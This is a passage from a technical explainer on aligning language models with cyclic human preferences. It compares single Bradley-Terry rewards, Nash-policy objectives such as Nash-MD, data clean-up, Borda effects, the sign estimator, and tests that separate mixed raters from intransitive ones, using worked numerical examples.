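The first bracket is the transitive part, an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking, and the second is the cyclic part. A response with a high enough reward beats every member of the cycle, whatever the vectors contribute. The method draws on a game theory result that any skew-symmetric score splits in exactly one way into a difference of rewards and a remainder that averages to zero for every response.

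For a small set of responses, the split takes a few lines of arithmetic. Each response's reward is its average log-odds against all the responses, including zero against itself. Subtracting the differences in reward from the pairwise log-odds leaves the cyclic part. In the population of four rankings, the rewards are 0.07 for A, 0.15 for B and −0.22 for C.

| Preference | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
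|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.079 | 0.484 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.363 | 0.484 |
| C over A | 0.201 | −0.284 | 0.484 |

The population's preferences therefore combine a ranking of B over A over C with a cycle in which each response would beat the next 62% of the time. The ranking alone gives probabilities within about a percentage point of the fitted Bradley-Terry model's, because that model leaves out the cycle.

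A model that used only vectors could represent everything the hybrid can if its vectors had two more coordinates, because the reward is equivalent to the pair (r, 1). The hybrid's advantage is that training does not have to discover the ranking in the vectors. A trained network also separates the ranking from the cycles less cleanly than the table does. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model the researchers found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the vectors may therefore have absorbed some of the ranking. A large vector part is thus weak evidence that the raters' preferences are strongly cyclic.

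The researchers also use the split to change the objective during training. In round t, they multiply the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so that the policy learns the broad ranking before the cycles. Both weights approach 1 over time, and the researchers prove that the average policy then approaches the Nash policy for the full preferences. But they report only three rounds of training, and in the third the weights are about 1.58 and 0.42, still far from 1.

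### A policy that no other policy beats

The second change concerns the objective. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a rater prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. The game-theoretic objective is:

maximise over π: the smallest, across rival policies π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

This describes a two-player game in which one player chooses π, the other chooses π′, and each wants raters to prefer its policy's responses. The objective selects the policy that does best when each policy faces the opponent that is strongest against it.

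That result is always exactly one half. No policy can guarantee more, because the rival could copy it and split the comparisons evenly. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, when players may randomise, the best result one player can guarantee equals the lowest result the other can hold them to. Both players have the same options, so both figures must be one half. A policy that guarantees this result is a Nash policy, and one exists for every possible set of preference probabilities.

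The population of four rankings shows how randomising helps. A policy that always produces A loses to C, one that always produces C loses to B, and one that always produces B loses to A. Suppose a mixed policy produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against a rival that always produces A, it loses 10 percentage points relative to an even split when it produces B and gains 5 when it produces C. It breaks even if 5c = 10b, which makes C twice as likely as B. Against a rival that always produces B, it gains 10 points with A and loses 20 with C, so to break even it must produce A twice as often as C.

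The Nash policy therefore produces A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7, or about 57%, 14% and 29%. It wins half its comparisons against A, since (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.55) / 7 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives one half for B and C. No mixture of the three can therefore win more than half its comparisons against the Nash policy.

The standard method would always produce B, but the Nash policy produces it least often. The Nash policy includes B only to keep a rival from exploiting C's 5-point lead over A. B beats C by 20 points, so one part B is enough to offset that lead for every four parts A.

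The Nash policy depends on the relative sizes of the majorities' margins over 50%, not their absolute sizes. If 51% preferred A to B, 52% preferred B to C and 50.5% preferred C to A, the policy would still be 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. In the earlier example of an emphatic minority and a mild majority, raters are almost evenly split on every pair, but the Nash policy is still about 31% A, 39% B and 31% C. Most datasets could not reveal the small differences that determine this mix.

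Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash policy responds more smoothly than a reward-maximising one to small changes in the population of raters. In their example, three types of rater are almost equally common. A tiny change in their shares makes the reward-maximising policy switch completely from one response to another, but changes the Nash policy only slightly.

This holds as long as the preferences form a cycle. Suppose the share of raters who prefer C to A falls from 55% to 51% in the population of four rankings. The Nash policy then produces A about 65% of the time, B 3% and C 32%. If the share falls to 49%, A beats both alternatives and the Nash policy always produces it, so a two-point shift among raters cuts C from about 32% to zero. A penalty for diverging from the reference model would smooth out this jump, as it would for a reward-maximising policy.

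### From voting theory to language models

This solution comes from social choice theory. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s under the name "maximal lotteries". In an election with a majority cycle, any single winner would lose a head-to-head vote to another candidate. Kreweras and Fishburn proposed choosing the winner by lottery, with the candidates' chances set so that no other lottery would be more popular.

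The idea entered machine learning through dueling bandits, a problem in which a program repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. A search engine does this when it mixes two candidate rankings of web pages and records which one's results users click. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) doubted that real problems reliably have one and proposed a randomised target called the von Neumann winner. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner.

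Dudík and colleagues assumed only that A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating A add up to 1. They also extended the von Neumann winner to choices that depend on context, such as the user or the search query. The program then chooses among rules for acting, and the winner is a random mix of rules that no single rule beats on average. A language model's policy is also a rule for acting, with the prompt as the context.

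One of their algorithms finds the mix by running two copies of a learning program against each other. Swamy and colleagues simplify this in self-play preference optimisation by having one policy play against itself, which works because both players face the same game. The developer samples several responses from the policy and has raters or a preference model compare them. Each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

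In the version that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes, each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy:

π_t+1(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The win rate is a scalar reward for that round, so a developer can reuse ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward changes as the policy does. In the population of four rankings, a policy that starts with an even mix first moves towards B. As B becomes common, A wins more often and its share grows. This helps C, which then helps B.

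The current policy may circle around the Nash policy without settling on it. The usual guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds, whose shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This is awkward for large language models because using the average would mean storing every past version.

The developer also has to choose the game's payoff. Zhang and colleagues use the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, which gives more credit for lopsided victories. For the population of four rankings, this changes the solution slightly, to about 58.3% A, 13.8% B and 27.9% C. C then beats the policy about 50.2% of the time. The difference is negligible here, but a policy that solves the log-odds game is not guaranteed to win at least half its comparisons.

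### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Nash-MD to make the current policy settle down. The letters stand for mirror descent, the family of optimisation methods it comes from. Both players now pay a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the first player's payoff is:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The penalty is the same as in standard training, and it gives the game exactly one Nash policy. Each update then has two steps:

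1. Blend the current policy with the reference model: π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Raise the probability of responses that beat the blend: π_t+1(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

Nash-MD trains the current policy against a blend of that policy and the reference model, while simple self-play trains it against itself. The pull towards the reference model damps the circling, and the developer only has to store the current policy and the reference model. The learning rate at update t, counting from zero, is η = 2 / (τ(t + 2)), so it falls over time.

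The table shows the algorithm's progress on the population of four rankings, starting from a reference model that produces each response equally often, with τ = 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one update | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| After two updates | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| After three updates | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Nash policy with the penalty | 44% | 34% | 22% |
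| Nash policy without the penalty | 57% | 14% | 29% |

B leads after the first update because it does best against an even mix. Its success makes A more valuable, and A overtakes it on the third update.

The penalty has a noticeable cost. A rival that always produced A would beat the penalised Nash policy 52.4% of the time. Reducing τ to 0.01 brings the solution much closer to the original one, at 58% A, 17% B and 25% C, but weakens the convergence guarantee. Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates:

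KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

Here π* is the penalised Nash policy and π_T is the current one. The bound falls in proportion to 1/T and applies to the current policy, not to an average of past versions. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates when τ = 0.1 and about 8 million when τ = 0.01. The algorithm may converge much faster than these worst-case figures, but the guarantee weakens as the penalised game gets closer to the original.

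The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can set every response's probability separately and knows each win rate exactly. Neither is possible for a language model. The practical version draws one response from the current policy and another from a blend of that policy and the reference model, uses the preference model to judge which is better, and adjusts the network's parameters accordingly. The developer chooses the reference model's share of the blend. With a share of zero, the method is simple self-play. Raising the share to one fixes the opponent, so the method is no longer a game and is close to ordinary reward maximisation.

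### When a Nash policy mixes responses

Liu and colleagues use the game-theoretic objective to make a stronger case against rewards. They first show that no reward can match a majority cycle and that, under the Luce model, a limited panel almost certainly produces such a cycle as the number of responses grows. They then ask when a Nash policy would produce more than one response, which they see as a way to preserve minority preferences.

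One theorem states that, if no pair of responses is tied, a Nash policy mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in pairwise comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only Nash policy produces it every time. A cycle among some of the responses is therefore not enough to cause mixing. Suppose three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of raters. The Nash policy always produces the fourth, and the cycle has no effect.

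A Condorcet winner beats any policy that sometimes produces another response, so the only Nash policy is to always produce the winner. If every response loses to some other response, any policy that always produces the same response can be beaten, so a Nash policy must randomize.

Liu and colleagues show that when there is no Condorcet winner, there is a smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. A Nash policy produces only responses from this group. If the group has three members, the policy produces all three, as in the population of four rankings. If the group is larger, the policy may never produce some of its members. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the policy produces three of them with equal probability and never produces the fourth.

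They also prove that, for a fixed panel of raters drawing rankings from a Luce model with bounded weights, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, this probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and with large panels the rate approaches 1/n. They conclude that Nash policies will usually mix responses, whereas reward maximisation tends to collapse to a single response.

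Like the theorem about cycles, this result depends on the panel being limited. In an unlimited population of such raters with unequal weights, the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy would always produce it. A developer who fitted the whole population's preferences more accurately would therefore get less varied responses.

A Nash policy can also treat a minority worse than a Bradley-Terry reward does. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank X over Y over Z, and three rank Z over X over Y. There is no cycle, and Z is the Condorcet winner with 60% support against each alternative, so the Nash policy always produces Z. The Bradley-Terry reward selects X, which has the highest average win rate, at 70%. Nobody ranks X last, but two raters rank Z last. Liu and colleagues count Z as the better result because a majority prefers it to X, but it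 does not preserve the minority's preferences.

### What a developer does not need to know

Liu and colleagues assume that every individual has a strict ranking of the responses. Their impossibility result therefore rules out a single reward shared by everyone, but not a separate reward for each type of individual. A mixture reward model with enough types could always represent such a population, so their conclusion that developers need to model pairwise preferences directly does not follow.

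The Nash objective can also use a mixture reward model instead of a general preference model, because both predict the pooled percentages. With four types and large enough gaps between the rewards each type assigns, a mixture model would reproduce the 60%, 70% and 55% almost exactly, and the resulting Nash policy would be almost the same mix of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. A developer could therefore accept that cycles come from disagreement among consistent raters and still choose a Nash policy for them.

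Proponents are still right in their main claim, that a developer can calculate a Nash policy without any view on what causes cycles. Populations with the same pooled percentages have the same Nash policy, whether their individual raters are consistent or cyclic. The developer does not have to choose the number of rater types, record who made each comparison, or decide how one type's reward compares with another's. The method would also work if some raters were consistent and others were not, which is probably closer to the truth than either extreme.

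A game-theoretic objective still depends on accurate percentages. The policy for the population of four rankings mixes three responses because 55% of raters prefer C to A. If most of a small panel happened to prefer A to C, and the panel's other majorities matched the population's, the developer would train a policy that always produces A. General preference models don't protect against sampling error, because they can represent cycles that come from it as easily as real ones.

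Because the method is indifferent to the source of a cycle, it also cannot use information about that source. The Nash policy offers the same lottery whether the cycle comes from four consistent groups or from cyclic tendencies that everyone shares. With consistent groups, a developer who can recognise a user's group could give that user their favourite response, but no such favourite exists when everyone's preferences are cyclic.

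Pooled percentages also don't measure how strongly anyone feels. In Shirali and colleagues' example about summary length, medium summaries are the Condorcet winner, so a Nash policy would make the same compromise as a single Bradley-Terry reward.

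## The case for keeping a single reward

Defenders of a single reward can accept that no set of scores reproduces a cycle but doubt that this matters much. They can argue that many cycles are weak or come from labelling mistakes, and that a score takes little compute and is good enough for choosing between responses. A reward model processes each response once, and fitting it does not require a record of who made each comparison. It is also easy to inspect, because a developer can sort thousands of responses by score, read the top ones, and notice if the model has started to favour length or flattery.

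A score can be useful without reproducing every preference. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no majority cycle, some response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. A reward that follows the majorities ranks that response first and so makes the same choice as a Nash policy. Even if other responses form a cycle, a score can rank a Condorcet winner first while getting some pairs in the cycle wrong. A single score has no correct response to rank first only when every response loses to some other.

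Even then, using a single reward may do little harm. In the population of four rankings, a policy that always produces A loses only to C, by 55% to 45%. In any cycle of three, a developer can choose the response that loses by the smallest margin, which is small when the cycle is weak. The standard method, however, chooses B, which loses to A by 60% to 40%. Part of the harm therefore comes from how developers fit the score rather than from using only one.

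### Cleaning the data before training

Some researchers treat a preference cycle as a sign of a mistaken judgment. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) has an AI judge compare several responses to the same question, then draws an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. If there is one true ranking and most arrows follow it, a wrong arrow contradicts many correct ones, forming many cycles. The method looks for a cycle-free set of arrows that excludes those in the most cycles, and uses that set to train the policy.

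*ELSPR* (2025) applies a similar idea to the training data of language models that act as judges. It finds groups of responses linked by cycles, replaces the preferences within each group with a cycle-free order that may include ties, and keeps only the judgements that agree with the result.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning on widely used benchmarks, and infers that most of the cycles were noise. The gains suggest that the deleted preferences were less reliable than the rest. But a benchmark that scores every response by one standard would not show whether a real majority preference had been lost.

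*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest clean-up, which starts from 40 million comparisons. In the first stage, people label some of them under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools to check facts. The developers train a reward model, test it on these human labels, and retrieve up to eight similar comparisons for each one it gets wrong. Several language models then relabel the retrieved comparisons, guided by similar human-labelled examples. The developers repeat this process eight times.

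The second stage needs no further human labelling. The pipeline keeps a label if it matches the prediction of the best reward model so far. Otherwise, language models judge the comparison again. Another check uses a reward model trained only on human-verified labels. The developers kept 26 million comparisons and also tried reversing the labels on the rest.

They then trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on the cleaned data. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncleaned comparisons did not improve on the starting model, but adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed helped. This is good evidence that many of the discarded labels were wrong, because reversing correct labels should make the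 model worse.

The weakness is that the reward model checking the labels is itself a Bradley-Terry model, so its ranking must contradict at least one majority in any cycle. Trained on the population of four rankings, it would rank B over A over C. A filter that kept only the labels matching this ranking would discard 60% of the A–B labels, 30% of the B–C labels and 55% of the C–A labels, and the remaining data would look unanimous. The real pipeline is less strict because it reviews disputed labels again, but it is still designed to find one correct label per comparison.

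### What a single reward learns from mixed raters

If the disagreement is real, a developer who keeps one reward needs to know how it combines the raters' preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem in terms of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they used, or a momentary lapse. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda score, their average win rate against the others. In the population of four rankings, B comes first with a Borda score of 0.55, compared with 0.525 for A.

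The name comes from a voting rule that tends to favour consensus candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this tendency could make a model feel like "the safe average" even without explicit safety training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise of the same shape to every response. The Borda ranking can favour the wrong response when a minority has much more at stake. They imagine a chatbot that advises students, most of them from high-income families, on college admissions. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so answers that leave them out get a higher reward. This slightly improves the answers for most users but could greatly harm the students who need the money.

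A Borda score averages percentiles. It replaces each rater's utility for a response with the share of responses that rater likes less, so a favourite that would change a rater's life counts no more than any other favourite. The researchers say that giving extreme preferences more weight could also be dangerous.

A Borda ranking can also contradict majority preferences that contain no cycle. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that this happens even when raters compare every pair equally often. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, but the Borda rule selects red, which nobody ranks last. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but a developer who wants to avoid responses that some users hate might prefer the Borda result.

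*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes two results showing how a single reward can agree with majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy achieve this by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. Xiao and colleagues find that no change is necessary if a single evaluator labels each pair, but this is less reassuring because each "majority" is then one person.

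Another problem with Borda scores is that raters can gain by lying. Suppose a third of the raters who rank A over B over C pretend to prefer C to B. B's score falls to 0.50, and A wins with 0.525. (The tactic has its risks. If the whole group lied, C would win.)

### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s:

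P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the means into a probability. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced score levels. In both, the spread represents the effect of hidden context, so more data does not necessarily shrink it.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic. Raters judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model did not receive labels showing which criterion they used. For the normal version, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The method had therefore detected the conflict between the criteria.

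They also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. The version with score levels did so for 32% at first, but for only 13% when the researchers ranked each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

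This method does not remove cycles. The version with normal distributions always predicts that a majority prefers the response with the higher mean, so it cannot represent a cycle. The version with score levels can represent some cycles, because the non-transitive dice described earlier are distributions over score levels. But once a developer ranks responses by a mean or a percentile, each response has a single number again. The developer still gains a warning about where raters or criteria conflict.

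### The choice of pairs can decide the winner

The main objection to a single reward is that it depends on which pairs raters happened to compare. Munos and colleagues prove that if a fitted Bradley-Terry model gets the win rate wrong for even one pair, a different mix of the same responses would produce different rewards. For example, suppose the fitted reward understates how often A beats B. Adding more copies of B then raises A's average win rate by more than the reward predicts, so the reward has to change.

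The table shows what happens in the population of four rankings when a developer omits one pair and samples the others equally.

| Pair left out | Ranking by the fitted reward |
|---|---|
| None | B, A, C |
| B and C | C, A, B |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| C and A | A, B, C |

Without B–C comparisons, the model learns only that 60% of raters prefer A to B and that 55% prefer C to A. It can fit both figures exactly, but it then predicts that about 65% prefer C to B, when only 30% do. Any of the three responses can rank first, depending on which pair is missing from the data, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

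Less extreme imbalances also change the ranking. If A–B and A–C comparisons are equally common, A overtakes B when B–C comparisons are less than two thirds as common as either, and C ranks first when they are less than one fifth as common.

Removing a cycle from the data can have the same effect as omitting a pair. When three responses form a cycle, each preference belongs to exactly one cycle, so counting cycles gives no reason to suspect one preference more than another. Deleting any one preference breaks the cycle, but which one is deleted determines which response wins.

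*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that near-duplicates are another problem. If the developer adds a close copy of B to the example and samples all pairs equally, A comes first with 0.55 against 0.53 for B, because A now beats both copies. A developer can sample three responses evenly, but a language model can produce countless variations, with no obvious way to decide how many should count.

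### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep a single reward but change how they fit it. In standard training, the size of the reward gap between winner and loser matters. Their method uses only the sign of the gap, and maximises:

the average of sign(r(winner) − r(loser))

The sign is +1 if the reward puts the two responses in the order the rater chose and −1 if it reverses them, however large the gap between their rewards. In the population of four rankings, when raters compare every pair equally often, the standard order of B, A, C agrees with 52% of choices. The order A, B, C agrees with 58%, the highest share for any ranking, so the sign estimator puts A first.

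This partly answers the objection about sampling. If the majorities contain no ties or cycles, the sign estimator recovers their ranking from enough comparisons of every pair, however unevenly the developer samples them. If there is a cycle, sampling can still decide the winner. In the example, C comes first if B–C comparisons are less than a quarter as common as each of the others.

The researchers aim to rank responses by average utility. They assume that raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, as in a normal distribution, and prove that a majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Even then, standard training can get the order wrong. In one case they analyse, it gives less weight to raters with firm preferences than to those who waver.

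Their result rules out majority cycles, because average utility is a single number per response. However, they assume symmetry only for each response separately, which is too weak. Suppose the three equal groups in Condorcet's paradox give their first, second and third choices utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Each response's utilities are symmetric around 1, but if raters choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, about 53% prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The proof also requires the differences in utility between responses to be symmetric. This holds if each rater's departures from the average are matched by another rater's opposite departures on every response. The sign estimator's guarantee therefore applies only to populations without majority cycles.

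Without symmetry, the estimator can also give too little weight to a minority's strong preferences. Suppose 70% of raters give one response a utility of 1, the other 30% give it −4, and everyone gives the alternative 0. The alternative has the higher average utility, but the first response wins 52% of comparisons, so standard training and the sign estimator both rank that response higher.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people built from real people's survey answers. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to another across 43,834 pairs, and the researchers fitted a utility function to each person. They then generated choices and tried to recover the average utility. The standard reward disagreed with the true average about 12% of the time, and the sign estimator about 8%. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between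 the estimated and true utility vectors from 63° to 41° (0° would be a perfect match). The simulation did not enforce the symmetry assumption, so the method may still work when the assumption doesn't hold exactly.

The sign estimator also beat the version of expectation-maximisation that Chakraborty and colleagues used to sort raters into types, even though the sign estimator ignored who had made each comparison. Expectation-maximisation improved on the standard reward with two types, but its results worsened with three or five. These findings support a single reward when the goal is to estimate one average for everyone. The simulation did not test whether separate rewards would serve each person better, and none of the simulated people had cyclic preferences because each had a scalar utility.

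The new loss is harder to optimise, because small changes to the rewards usually leave every sign unchanged. Training therefore uses a smooth approximation that becomes steeper over time. The method can also need a lot of data. Its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

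## Which tests can tell mixed raters from intransitive ones

A preference cycle can come from consistent raters who disagree with one another, or from raters whose own preferences are cyclic. Sometimes the cycle in the pooled percentages is too strong for consistent raters to produce, so disagreement cannot be the whole explanation. But pooled percentages can never rule out cyclic raters, because raters who don't have to be consistent can produce any percentages.

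### The triangle inequality

Any strict ranking of three responses agrees with either one or two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. It cannot agree with all three, because they form a cycle, and it cannot reject all three, because the opposite preferences also form a cycle. If every rater has a strict ranking, averaging over the population gives:

1 ≤ P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

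The lower limit is equivalent to P(A ≻ C) ≤ P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C). Researchers call this the triangle inequality because it resembles the rule that one side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two combined. The upper limit is the same inequality applied to the reverse cycle, and it is the one that matters for a majority cycle.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. A consistent rater can hold at most two of these preferences, so if every rater were consistent, the three shares would sum to at most 2. They sum to 2.4, so at least 40% of the raters must hold all three preferences. In the population of four rankings, the sum is 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.55 = 1.85, which is within the limit.

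The inequality assumes that the same population judges every pair. If a developer sent the A–B comparisons to programmers, the B–C comparisons to doctors and the C–A comparisons to lawyers, the sum could reach 3 even if every rater were consistent. Assigning pairs to raters at random avoids this problem. The sum can also exceed 2 by chance in a small sample. If the true figure were 70% for each pair, a researcher would need about 250 independent comparisons per pair to place the sum of 2.1 two standard errors above 2.

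A majority cycle that satisfies the inequality can always come from consistent raters. In one such population, the ranking A > B > C has a share of P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − 1, B > C > A has P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) − 1, and C > A > B has P(C ≻ A) + P(A ≻ B) − 1. In the running example, these shares are 30%, 25% and 15%. The remaining 30% is divided equally between any one ranking and its reverse. These last two groups split evenly on every pair, so they only move the percentages towards one half, and the totals are 60%, 70% and 55%.

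### More than three responses

With more responses, each set of pairwise percentages can be plotted as a point in space, with one coordinate per pair. The strict rankings are the corners of a solid called the linear ordering polytope, and mixtures of rankings fill the solid. Each flat face corresponds to one condition that the percentages must satisfy to come from a mixture.

| Responses | Faces of the solid | Kinds of condition |
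|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 |
| 6 | 910 | 5 |
| 7 | 87,472 | 27 |
| 8 | at least 488,602,996 | at least 12,231 |

These counts come from *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015). With up to five responses, the only conditions are that no probability is negative and that every set of three responses satisfies the triangle inequality. With six responses, these conditions account for only 70 of the 910 faces.

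Preferences can satisfy the triangle inequality even when some raters are intransitive. Suppose a model writes three answers and then revises each one. Every rater prefers each revision to the originals of the other two answers, but raters split evenly between each revision and its own original, and on every remaining pair. No set of three responses violates the triangle inequality, and there is no majority cycle. But a transitive rater can prefer the original to its own revision for at most one answer. A rater who did so for two answers would prefer original 1 to revision 1, revision 1 to original 2, original 2 to revision 2, and revision 2 to original 1, which is a cycle. Because of the even splits, raters prefer the original to its own revision for an average of 1.5 answers, so some raters must be intransitive.

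No finite set of simple conditions is enough for every number of responses, according to a proof by Fishburn and Falmagne cited in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022). But a computer can search for a suitable mixture without listing every condition the percentages must meet. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) represents rankings as paths through a network. In one such network, each point is a set of responses already ranked, and each link adds one more response. Each link carries a share of the population, and the computer checks whether any such flow reproduces the observed percentages. With eight responses the network has 1,024 links, which a computer can handle easily.

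### How strong a cycle each explanation allows

The triangle inequality limits the strength of a cycle among consistent raters. The three majority percentages in the cycle can add up to at most 200%, so the smallest cannot exceed 66.7%. The textbook Condorcet population, with three equal groups, reaches this limit.

Narrower explanations put a lower ceiling on the smallest majority in a cycle. One such explanation is that each response gets a fresh, independent score at each reading, like the non-transitive dice described earlier. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) credits Steinhaus and Trybuła with noticing in 1959 that such scores can form a cycle. Usiskin calculated in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (1964) that the smallest of the three majorities can then be at most about 61.8%.

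A few scores are enough to reach that figure. Let B always score 3. Independently, let A score 5 with probability t and 1 otherwise, and let C score 2 with probability t and 6 otherwise. Then A beats B with probability t, and B beats C with probability t. C beats A unless A scores 5 and C scores 2, so C wins with probability 1 − t². The three probabilities are equal when t² + t = 1, which gives t ≈ 0.618.

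| Explanation of the choices | Highest possible value of the smallest majority |
|---|---|
| One score per response, with identical independent noise | 50% (no cycle) |
| Two Bradley-Terry types | 54.7% |
| Independent random scores of any shape | 61.8% |
| Any mixture of strict rankings | 66.7% |
| Raters with cyclic preferences | 100% |

A cycle above one of these limits rules out the corresponding explanation, but a cycle below it does not guarantee that the explanation works. For example, if the majorities are 60%, 80% and 80%, the smallest is below 61.8%, but they add up to 220%, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. When all three majorities are equal, the last three limits are exact.

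Usiskin shows that consistent raters can produce larger majorities in longer cycles, up to (n − 1)/n in a cycle of n responses. This limit is 67% for three responses, 75% for four and 90% for ten. Majorities of 80% are therefore compatible with consistent raters in a cycle of ten, but not in a cycle of three.

Independent random scores can exactly reproduce the win percentages from the population of four rankings, which two Bradley-Terry types cannot quite match. Suppose B always scores 3, A scores 5 (60% of the time) or 1 (40%), and C scores 6 (25%), 4 (5%) or 2 (70%). The higher score wins, so A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time, even though the raters have no lasting differences.

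That is possible because random scores are a special case of a mixture of rankings. At any moment, the three scores put the responses in some order, and the mixture consists of the orders that can occur. The triangle inequality therefore doesn't distinguish a population with several fixed rankings from one person whose ranking keeps changing. Psychologists use it to study individuals whose rankings change. To reassess claims that individuals are intransitive, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, treat one person's repeated choices as draws from a mixture of rankings.

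### Different populations with the same percentages

When a cycle satisfies the triangle inequality, we can't tell from the pooled percentages whether mixed raters or intransitive ones produced it. Each population in this table produces the same 60%, 70% and 55% as the running example.

| Raters' preferences | Original population | Alternative population | Mostly cyclic population |
|---|---|---|---|
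| A > B > C | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| B > C > A | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| C > A > B | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| A > C > B | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| B > A > C | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The percentages are therefore compatible with any share of cyclic raters from zero to 85%. Raters with no lasting preferences would also produce them if each rater chose at random with these probabilities.

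Even if we assume that every rater is consistent, the pooled data can't tell us which population produced them. In both the original and alternative populations, 30% of raters rank A > B > C, 25% rank B > C > A and 15% rank C > A > B. The remaining 30% split equally between a ranking and its reverse, which are B > C > A and A > C > B in the original population, and C > A > B and B > A > C in the alternative. Because these raters' choices cancel out on every pair, the pooled data are the same for both populations.

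This matters to a developer who wants to maximise average utility. As before, let each rater get a utility of 1 from their first choice, m from their second and 0 from their last.

| Average utility at m = 0.2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alternative population | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

A is the best response for the original population, and B is the best for the alternative. More comparisons would not help the developer choose between A and B, because the two populations have the same pairwise percentages. This is a small example of Shirali and colleagues' result that anonymous comparisons do not determine average reward. The exception is m = 0.5, where average utility depends only on the pairwise percentages.

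A developer who wants to give each rater their favourite faces the same ambiguity. C is the favourite of 15% of raters in the original population and 30% in the alternative. The Nash policy would be the same for both populations, so the ambiguity is a problem for mixture reward models but not for the game-theoretic objective.

### Several choices from the same rater

Recording who made each comparison helps tell the two populations apart, even if each rater judges only two pairs. In the original population, 40% of raters choose both B over C and C over A, compared with 25% in the alternative.

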